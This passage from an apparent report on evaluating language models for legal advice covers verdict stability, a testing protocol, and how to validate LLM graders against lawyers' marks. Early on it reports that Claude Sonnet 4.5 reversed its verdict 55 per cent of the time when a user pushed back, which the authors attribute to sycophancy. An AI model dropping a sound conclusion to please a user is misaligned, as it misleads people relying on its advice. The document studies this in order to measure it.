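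The format of the conversation also affects how often a model changes its conclusion. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 saw its own earlier verdict followed by a user's argument against it, it changed sides 55 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent in a fresh conversation. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with the user. GPT-5.1 changed sides slightly less often in this format, 11 per cent of the time compared with 17 per cent in a fresh conversation. An evaluation of advice for the public should include conversations in which the user argues against the model's earlier verdict, because a rider who argues with a chatbot about his fine is having one.

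### Whether the better argument wins

A judge model should side more often with an advocate that has better legal points. To test this, Suttle and Lillis gave an advocate a summary of the arguments from the real case and set it against the same model without the summary. The version with the summary won more often in all eight match-ups, usually by a small margin, which suggests that legal content plays some part in the judges' decisions. Suttle and Lillis calculate that the chance of one version winning all eight by luck is about 1 in 250, but this overstates the evidence because the match-ups used only two advocates and the same four judges.

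Two law graduates also compared 180 pairs of arguments for the same side and said which was more likely to persuade a judge. Both ranked GPT-5.1 highest, as the judge models did. Neither ranked GPT-4o lowest, although the judge models consistently found it the least persuasive. The judge models may be responding to something that lawyers don't value. But the two graduates agreed on only 100 of the 180 pairs (kappa = 0.116), so their rankings are weak evidence that the judge models are wrong.

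There is also no correct amount of persuadability. A judge who can't be moved by any argument isn't really considering what the parties say, while one who always sides with the better speaker puts a rider who can't afford a lawyer at a disadvantage. Suttle and Lillis would like to see the same test run on senior lawyers and judges. Until someone does that, nobody can say whether the 73 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is high or normal.

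### Facts that should and shouldn't matter

Posner and Saran ran each of the eight versions of the car-accident case 25 times on GPT-5. Details meant to win or lose sympathy, such as whether someone was a paramedic or a drug dealer, never changed its verdicts. The verdicts also stayed the same when Posner and Saran told the model it was in an experiment and asked it to consider sympathy.

None of the other seven models tested showed an effect of sympathy either, but Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout tended, like the human judges, to avoid the state law that capped the injured woman's damages. Varying only the parties' characters would have missed this weakness, so evaluators should vary several details of a case.

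She also needs at least one change that ought to alter the answer, since a model that always gives the same answer would pass every other test. Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, did this with real contracts. They hid a term the parties had negotiated and asked models to predict it from the rest of the document. The models were right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for experienced lawyers. When the researchers rewrote other terms of the deal, the predictions moved in the direction the new wording implied.

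Their results are also a reason for caution about treating agreement between models as evidence that an answer is correct. Models with different training and different prompts kept giving the same answer, but they were right only about 60 per cent of the time when the parties had chosen an unusual term.

### A protocol

An evaluator could run the following tests on each question. The numbers of runs are suggestions. Every run should start a new conversation and use the same settings that real users get.

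| Test on the scooter case | Runs | Direction to report |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the identical question | 20 | None |
| Reword it five ways, after a lawyer confirms that the meaning is unchanged | 4 per wording | Which wordings favour the town |
| Present the town's case first, then the rider's first | 10 per order | How often the side presented first wins |
| Make the rider a paramedic, then a drug dealer | 10 per version | How much better the paramedic does |
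| Give the town the stronger advocate, then the rider | 10 per version | How often the stronger advocate wins |
| Add a regulation that defines "vehicle" to include anything with a motor | 10 with it, 10 without | How far the verdict moves towards the town |

For the first test, she reports the chance that two runs disagree. For the others, she needs to separate the effect of the change from ordinary variation. She calculates how often a run of one version disagrees with a run of another, and subtracts how often two runs of the same version disagree. If the model upholds the fine in a share *p* of runs with one version and *q* with the other, the difference is

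[*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*)] − [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] = (*p* − *q*)².

Suppose the model upholds the fine 80 per cent of the time when the town goes first and 50 per cent when the rider does. Two runs in different orders then disagree 50 per cent of the time, and two runs in the same order disagree 41 per cent of the time on average. The difference is 0.09, and its square root is 0.3, which is the 30-point shift. Averaging these differences over all the questions and then taking the square root gives the typical size of the shift, even if order helps the town on some questions and the rider on others. In the direction column, those opposite shifts would cancel out.

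Ten runs per version give little information about any single question, because chance alone can produce an apparent shift of about 44 points in the worst case. Over 100 questions, the same noise moves the average shift by only about 4 points either way, so adding questions is better than adding runs.

Testing the effect of wording takes more than one variant because any change to the prompt can slightly shift a model's answers. In their earlier war-crimes experiment, Posner and Saran couldn't be sure whether new instructions changed GPT-4o's decisions because of their content or only because the words were different.

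A program can collect the verdicts if the prompt asks for the winner's name on the last line. Suttle and Lillis discarded only 35 of 24,000 trials for lack of a clear name. But they noticed that the name occasionally contradicted the reasoning above it, so someone should read a sample of the responses.

### Honest uncertainty or stubbornness

A change of verdict is always a fault on a settled question, but it is less clear how stable the verdict should be on the scooter question. A model that upholds the fine in 12 of 20 runs splits in almost the same proportion as the twelve lawyers. That split may reflect a close case, or the verdict may depend on a rounding error. A model that upholds the fine in all 20 runs may have weighed both sides, or it may have failed to account for the opposing arguments.

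GPT-5's perfect record on the car-accident case has the same ambiguity. Posner and Saran found that under South Dakota's looser standard, in all 100 runs, GPT-5 chose the state where both parties lived. Between 18 and 75 per cent of human judges did so, depending on which of the four versions of the case was used. If both choices are defensible, a litigant can't judge the risk of losing from GPT-5's verdict.

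Models' answers may generally vary too little. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared models with people on 25 difficult questions about what is reasonable. The models' answers tended to align with people's but varied less than people's did.

Asking for a probability as well as a verdict helps the evaluator tell these cases apart. In each run, she asks the model who should win and how likely a randomly chosen local lawyer would be to uphold the fine. Four invented models illustrate what she might find.

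| Verdicts in 20 runs | Stated chance that a lawyer would uphold | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 12 uphold, 8 quash | About 58% in every run | Honest uncertainty |
| 20 uphold | About 58% in every run | A settled view of a case it recognises as close |
| 20 uphold | About 95% in every run | Stubbornness |
| 12 uphold, 8 quash | 95% when it upholds, 5% when it quashes | Instability that the model doesn't recognise |

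A grader who looks only at the verdicts can't tell the first model from the last, or the second, which is most like a good lawyer, from the third.

The evaluator has to look at each run's probability before averaging. The last model's average is 59 per cent, which almost matches the panel, although every answer is badly overconfident. If she calculates the Brier score from the average, the model gets 0.243, as good as the first two. If she scores each run and then averages the scores, it gets 0.44, worse than the stubborn model's 0.38.

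She must ask the model to state the probability. She can easily extract the probabilities that some systems assign internally to "yes" and "no", but Purushothama and colleagues warn that these show how likely the model is to produce each word and don't measure its confidence.

A stated probability can also mislead, because a model might have learned to say "about 60 per cent" whenever a question sounds legal. The evaluator can test for this with the sale of Alice's bike, where 60 per cent would be a poor answer because nearly every lawyer would agree. The evaluator can also add the county regulation to the scooter case and check that the stated probability rises towards 100 per cent.

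Even justified uncertainty is a problem if the model's verdict decides the case. A model that upholds the fine in 60 per cent of runs would give two riders with identical cases different verdicts 48 per cent of the time. Taking the majority of 21 runs for each rider would reduce that to about 29 per cent. A court could remove the remaining inconsistency by running the model once and applying the verdict to every later rider, but chance would still have decided the first rider's case.

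## Using a language model as the grader

If twenty models each answer 500 questions, one lawyer working at JudgmentBench's median pace for rubric scoring would need almost 800 hours to mark all 10,000 answers once. Large evaluations therefore tend to use an LLM judge. Even JudgmentBench and the contracts study by Salinas and colleagues, both built on lawyers' judgments, used one for extra comparisons.

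### A grader with its own verdict

A model that can grade answers to the scooter case can also form its own view of how the case should be decided. If it would uphold the fine, it may mark a well-argued answer for quashing the fine as wrong. Human graders can have the same bias, but an evaluator can recruit lawyers who disagree about the outcome, whereas a single model applies the same bias to all 10,000 answers.

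Some indirect evidence supports this worry. *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (Enguehard, Van Ermengem et al., 2025) cites research showing that LLM judges without a reference answer do worst on questions they can't answer correctly themselves. One possible explanation is that the model works out its own answer and grades others by comparing them with it. That does little harm on a settled question if the model knows the law, but on a contested question it means the model treats its own verdict as the correct answer.

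Agreement with a majority label can't reveal the problem. Suppose an evaluator collects twenty well-reasoned answers to the scooter case, ten for each side, and labels them by the panel's seven-to-five vote to uphold the fine. A grader that passes every answer upholding the fine and fails every answer quashing it agrees with the labels 100 per cent of the time. A fair grader that passes all twenty agrees only 50 per cent of the time, so an evaluator using the usual validation would choose the biased grader.

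### What a forced choice hides

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) analyses another weakness of majority labels. To validate an LLM judge, researchers usually ask several people to rate each item, merge their ratings into a gold label and count how often the model matches it. Each person has to pick one rating (a forced choice), even if they consider more than one reasonable. For example, a comment may be toxic on one reading of the instructions and harmless on another. Guerdan and colleagues call this rating indeterminacy.

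They would instead ask each rater for a response set, meaning every rating that could reasonably apply. A response set resembles the acceptable set an evaluator collects from each lawyer, but contains ratings of an answer instead of conclusions about a case.

In one of their examples, 30 per cent of raters think both "yes" and "no" are reasonable, and half of those say "yes" when they have to choose. A legal version could ask lawyers whether the minority answer in the scooter case is "legally sound", which might mean that it is well argued or that it reaches the right result. Suppose 40 per cent of lawyers would accept only "sound", 30 per cent only "unsound" and 30 per cent either (the first two figures are invented). If the lawyers who would accept either rating split evenly when they have to choose, 55 per cent of all the lawyers choose "sound", although 70 per cent would accept it.

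Very different panels could produce the same 55 per cent. Perhaps 55 per cent accept only "sound" and 45 per cent accept only "unsound". Or perhaps 10 per cent accept only "sound" and 90 per cent accept either, so nobody objects to calling the answer sound. Asking a thousand more lawyers to choose wouldn't show which panel the evaluator has. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices determine the response sets only if every possible set has its own option on the form. Here the evaluator would need to add the option "either is reasonable".

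The missing option can also lead her to choose a poor grader, because people and models may resolve the same doubt differently. The table gives invented percentages for an answer that quashes the fine, which for the two LLM judges are percentages of repeated runs.

| | Only "sound" | Only "unsound" | Either | Choose "sound" when forced | Accept "sound" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 20% | 20% | 60% | 30% | 80% |
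| Grader A | 30% | 70% | 0% | 30% | 30% |
| Grader B | 20% | 20% | 60% | 70% | 80% |

Most lawyers who would accept either rating choose "unsound" when forced to pick one, perhaps out of caution. Grader A matches the lawyers' forced choices perfectly, while Grader B usually chooses the opposite rating. Yet B accepts the same ratings as the lawyers when it can accept more than one, whereas A never accepts both. If the evaluator wants to pass any answer that at least half the lawyers would accept as sound, B correctly passes this one, while A fails it.

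Guerdan and colleagues leave that threshold to whoever uses the grader. A test of research memos for lawyers might pass an answer that half of lawyers accept, while a test of advice for people without a lawyer might require three quarters of lawyers to accept it.

In the final version of their study, Guerdan and colleagues compared nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks. Graders selected through validation with forced choices performed as much as 31 per cent worse than those selected with response sets. In an example in the study's code repository, the best grader, OpenAI's o3-mini, ranked fourth by forced choices.

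The 31 per cent gap is the largest reported, and none of the tasks was legal. The human data also contained only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues had to simulate response sets for the human raters under a range of assumptions. Their experiments show how badly the usual validation can go wrong, but not how often it does. Still, the mechanism does not depend on the subject, and many lawyers can see both sides of a question, so the same problem could arise in legal grading.

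An evaluator who already has forced choices can keep them. In the experiments, about 100 items rated both ways were enough to estimate how raters turn their response sets into choices, and to correct the remaining ratings. The correction assumes that raters resolve doubt the same way on every item in a task. This assumption is risky in law, where a lawyer may give a doubtful answer the benefit of the doubt on a contract question but not on a criminal one. If the evaluator can't collect any new ratings, Guerdan and colleagues recommend comparing the model's answers with the full distribution of human choices instead of the majority label.

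The method works with a small number of separate options, so it suits the yes-or-no points of the scooter rubric better than a total out of 20.

### How closely models match human graders

An LLM judge can't be expected to agree with examiners much more closely than examiners agree with one another, so the level of agreement among examiners is the upper limit for assessing the judge's agreement with them.

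*GradeLegal* (Al Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026) provides one of the most detailed comparisons, using German law exams. It had 27 models mark 87 student solutions on the German scale from 0 to 18. Sixteen solutions came from a five-hour mock exam in public law about a city's ban on feeding pigeons. The other 71 came from a take-home assignment in criminal law and averaged about 6,600 words, more than four times the length of the mock exam solutions.

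Al Zubaer and colleagues measured agreement with the human marks by quadratic weighted kappa, a chance-corrected measure for marks on a scale:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared gap between the two graders' marks) ÷ (average squared gap after pairing their marks at random).

Because the gaps are squared, a four-point gap counts sixteen times as much as a one-point gap. GPT-5 did best overall, and its results depended heavily on what the prompt contained.

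| What GPT-5 received with the solution | Criminal law | Public law |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal instructions | 0.31 | 0.58 |
| Detailed instructions and a sample solution | 0.39 | 0.79 |
| Detailed instructions and a rubric | 0.56 | 0.85 |
| All three | 0.60 | 0.91 |

The rubric helped more than the sample solution, although the sample solution was more detailed. Al Zubaer and colleagues suggest that a model needs the number of points each element earns, which a sample solution doesn't include. This is useful for grading contested questions, because a rubric, unlike a sample solution, can leave the verdict open.

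In public law, the instructor's marks and those of assistants using his rubric also had a weighted kappa of 0.91, so GPT-5 matched the level of agreement between human graders. But this comparison covers only 16 solutions, and all the graders applied the rubric of the instructor who set the exam. Their agreement shows that people and GPT-5 can follow one professor's rubric, but it doesn't show that other professors would have written the same one.

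There is no human figure for criminal law, so the 0.60 could mean that GPT-5 graded badly or that the research assistants who gave the original marks were inconsistent. German examiners can be inconsistent, as the mock exam Nagl describes showed. The criminal-law rubric may also have lowered GPT-5's score, because a legal expert wrote it after the assistants had finished marking.

A grader can have a high kappa and still be lenient. In public law, GPT-5 gave a higher mark than the instructor on 60 per cent of solutions and a lower one on only 10 per cent. In criminal law, its mark differed from the human mark by at least two points on 58 per cent of solutions. The pass mark is four points, so errors of that size could change whether a weak student passes.

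Students in criminal law also had to answer the disputed question of whether a court could use drugs that the police had found in a search ordered by a prosecutor instead of a judge. Comparing GPT-5's errors on solutions that admitted the evidence with its errors on solutions that excluded it would show whether the model penalised one side, which an overall kappa can't show.

Results from American exams are similar. Al Zubaer and colleagues describe *Grading Machines*, a 2025 study by Cope, Frankenreiter and others in which GPT-5 marked 205 answers from four law school finals. Its marks correlated with the professors' at up to .93 when it had a detailed rubric and up to .80 when it had no explicit guidance.

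In the 1968 study of American law professors, a single professor's mark had a reliability of .58. If professors are no more consistent today, even a grader that always gave the profession's average mark would have a correlation of only about .76, the square root of .58, with one professor's marks. GPT-5's best result without guidance is already near this rough ceiling, and its .93 with the rubric is well above it. The rubric may have let GPT-5 reproduce an individual professor's marking, or the professors may have marked more consistently than those in 1968. Reproducing one professor's marks is useful to a professor with 200 scripts, but on a contested question the grader could also reproduce her view of who should win.

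### Marking one assertion at a time

Whole exam scripts are hard to grade partly because a single mark has to cover so much. LeMAJ, which Enguehard and colleagues built at the legal AI company Robin AI with Amazon Web Services, breaks an answer about a contract into separate assertions. A model labels each one correct, incorrect or irrelevant, and adds any important point that the answer missed. Two scores follow:

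correctness = correct ÷ (correct + incorrect)

relevance = 2 × correct ÷ (2 × correct + irrelevant + missing)

For example, an answer about payment terms scores 1 for correctness and 0.67 for relevance if it makes two correct assertions and one irrelevant one, and omits one point.

Two legal experts scored answers to 150 LegalBench questions about contracts to measure how often human graders agree, which serves as a ceiling for a model grader. When they scored whole answers on a five-point scale, they agreed about correctness 77 per cent of the time. This rose to 88 per cent when they labelled the separate assertions into which LeMAJ divides each answer. Agreement about relevance hardly changed, going from 53 to 54 per cent. Dividing the answers evidently helps experts agree about what a contract says, but not about what a client needs to know.

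LeMAJ's correctness score fell in the same band as the human score for 88 per cent of answers. This is weak evidence that it grades as well as the experts, because a grader that gave every answer full marks would have done almost as well. The test set combined the 150 answers, nearly all of them correct, with 20 that the researchers had deliberately made wrong or partly wrong.

LeMAJ's correlations with human scores are more informative. For correctness, the correlation was .70 on the LegalBench questions but only .26 on Robin AI's own data, possibly because the planted errors were easier to spot than natural ones. For relevance, the correlations were .35 and .37. The other automatic methods did worse on all four, so LeMAJ is an improvement, but it isn't yet a substitute for a lawyer.

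Its labels would also need to change for contested questions. The claim "The motorbike ruling covers anything with a motor" is arguable, so neither "correct" nor "incorrect" fits it. A grader without an "arguable" label has to pick one of those two, and will probably do so according to its own reading of the ruling.

### Grading a written judgment

Writing a judgment is closer to the scooter task than answering questions about a contract is. Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public procurement, selects its members partly by an exam. Candidates answer 50 multiple-choice questions and then have two hours to write a legal analysis of a case. Each part is worth 100 points. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and a Polish model called Bielik on the exam under the same rules as the human candidates.

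The models did satisfactorily on the multiple-choice questions, but the official committee failed all of them on the written part. LLM judges also marked the written answers, often differently from the committee. Karp and colleagues had little warning from their own measurements, because their results on the five past exams they used to prepare had looked good enough.

The study is a useful caution for anyone who uses an automatic grader to develop a legal model. It is weaker evidence about LLM judges in general, and its title goes too far. It covers only a handful of scripts, written about one case by three models that are now old. Marks from a single committee also don't show how much agreement to expect between human examiners, since another committee might have marked the same scripts differently. Some of the divergence from the official marks may therefore reflect the examiners' own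 inconsistency, but that inconsistency would have to be large to explain LLM judges passing work that the committee clearly failed.

### Building the human-graded sample

Bavaresco (2025) recommends checking an LLM judge against human ratings for the particular task before using it. For contested questions, a random sample of answers isn't enough for this check, because most of the good answers in it may take the same side.

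An evaluator could choose 50 contested questions and 20 settled ones. She would include a strong and a weak answer for each side of every contested question, and a right and a wrong answer to every settled one, for a total of 240 answers. Two lawyers who hold opposite views on a question would separately mark each of its answers, choosing "met", "not met" or "either is reasonable" for every rubric criterion. At JudgmentBench's pace, the marking would take about 38 hours in total.

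She then uses the same statistic to compare the lawyers with each other and the model with each lawyer. If the lawyers hardly agree about whether an answer mentions the pram ruling, the rubric is at fault and no grader can pass. If they agree with each other but not with the model, the grader has failed. She should calculate agreement separately for answers favouring each side, because a grader can agree closely with the lawyers overall and still mark good answers for the rider much lower than they do.

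### Checking for a preferred verdict

Before the model grades anything, the evaluator asks it to decide each contested question several times, each time in a new conversation. She then runs the opposite-verdict check on it, using pairs of answers that lawyers from both sides consider equally good. A lawyer should see only one version from each pair, but a model can mark both in separate conversations because neither conversation contains the other version. Having both marks makes the check much more sensitive. If the difference between the two marks has a standard deviation of 3 points (an invented figure), about 70 pairs give an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average bias of one point.

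A grader that fails the check might give an average of 16.5 points to versions that reach its own verdict and 14.5 to the others. Its written reasons can help explain the gap. They may include, for example, a claim that an answer ignores the motorbike ruling when the answer spends a paragraph on it. The evaluator can tell the grader that both verdicts are acceptable, or remove the conclusion from each answer before the grader marks the other criteria, though the reasoning will often still reveal the verdict. The evaluator needs to run the check again after either change.

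The evaluator also has the model mark answers she has deliberately damaged, as she did when testing the rubric. She can remove the pram ruling from one answer, add an invented precedent to another, and insert a ten-year prison sentence into a third. If the marks don't fall, the grader isn't reading closely enough, or her instruction to accept both results has made it too lenient.

### Combining several graders

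Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) found in *Rating Roulette* that an LLM judge can grade the same answer differently each time, so the evaluator should have the grader mark each answer at least three times. A grader fails this test if the same answer often passes in one run and fails in the next.

She should also use models from several companies, preferably none that wrote the answers. Enguehard and colleagues tried to stop the grader favouring its own writing by using one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write answers and a later version to grade them. This is a weak precaution, because two versions of one model probably share many preferences.

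Combining models can improve the marks. In *GradeLegal*, taking the median mark from three large open models raised the weighted kappa in public law to 0.88, from 0.79 for the best of the three alone. In criminal law it rose only from 0.45 to 0.47. For three smaller models, taking the lowest mark worked better than the median.

Taking the lowest mark is dangerous on contested questions because one biased grader can decide the result. If three graders give the minority answer 18, 17 and 9 points, and the 9 comes from a model biased against the verdict, the answer gets 9. The median would be 17, but it doesn't help if two of the three graders share the bias. That is quite possible, since none of the LLM judges in the Thai bar-exam study reproduced the minority reading. Graders fail this step if they agree with one another much more than with the lawyers. The evaluator can reduce the risk of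 shared bias by choosing graders that would reach different verdicts in the scooter case.

### Returning answers to people

LeMAJ offers a simple rule for deciding which answers lawyers need to review. An answer skips review only if its correctness score is 1 and its relevance score is at least 0.80 on Robin AI's data, or 0.85 on LegalBench. Enguehard and colleagues estimate that this saves up to 50 per cent of review time on the company's data and 30 per cent on LegalBench.

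The rule that only high scores avoid review helps with contested questions, because a lawyer still sees a good minority answer that the grader wrongly fails. If the evaluator sent lawyers only the answers on which several graders disagreed, she would lose that protection, since graders with the same bias agree. She could send them any answer whose marks differ by more than three points out of 20, any that cites a possibly invented authority, and every failed answer whose verdict is in the lawyers' acceptable sets. She should also send a random sample of the others.

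She should set the cut-offs on one part of the human-graded sample and test them on another. The cut-offs are unreliable if lawyers would have failed many of the answers they cleared. Even if lawyers find no serious error in 60 cleared answers, the true error rate could still be about 5 per cent. Another warning sign is that the answers returned to lawyers are mostly good work for one side. Lawyers may correct all of those marks, but the grader is still biased and saves little time on the questions where she most needs help.

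Passing these tests qualifies only the model version and prompt that were tested. In *GradeLegal*, GPT-5 had a weighted kappa of 0.60 in criminal law and 0.91 in public law, while GPT-5.1 had 0.09 and 0.36 with the same full prompt. Al Zubaer and colleagues used the providers' default settings, which may account for some of the drop. An evaluator who upgraded from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 without repeating the tests would have replaced a useful grader with one that was barely better than chance in criminal law.
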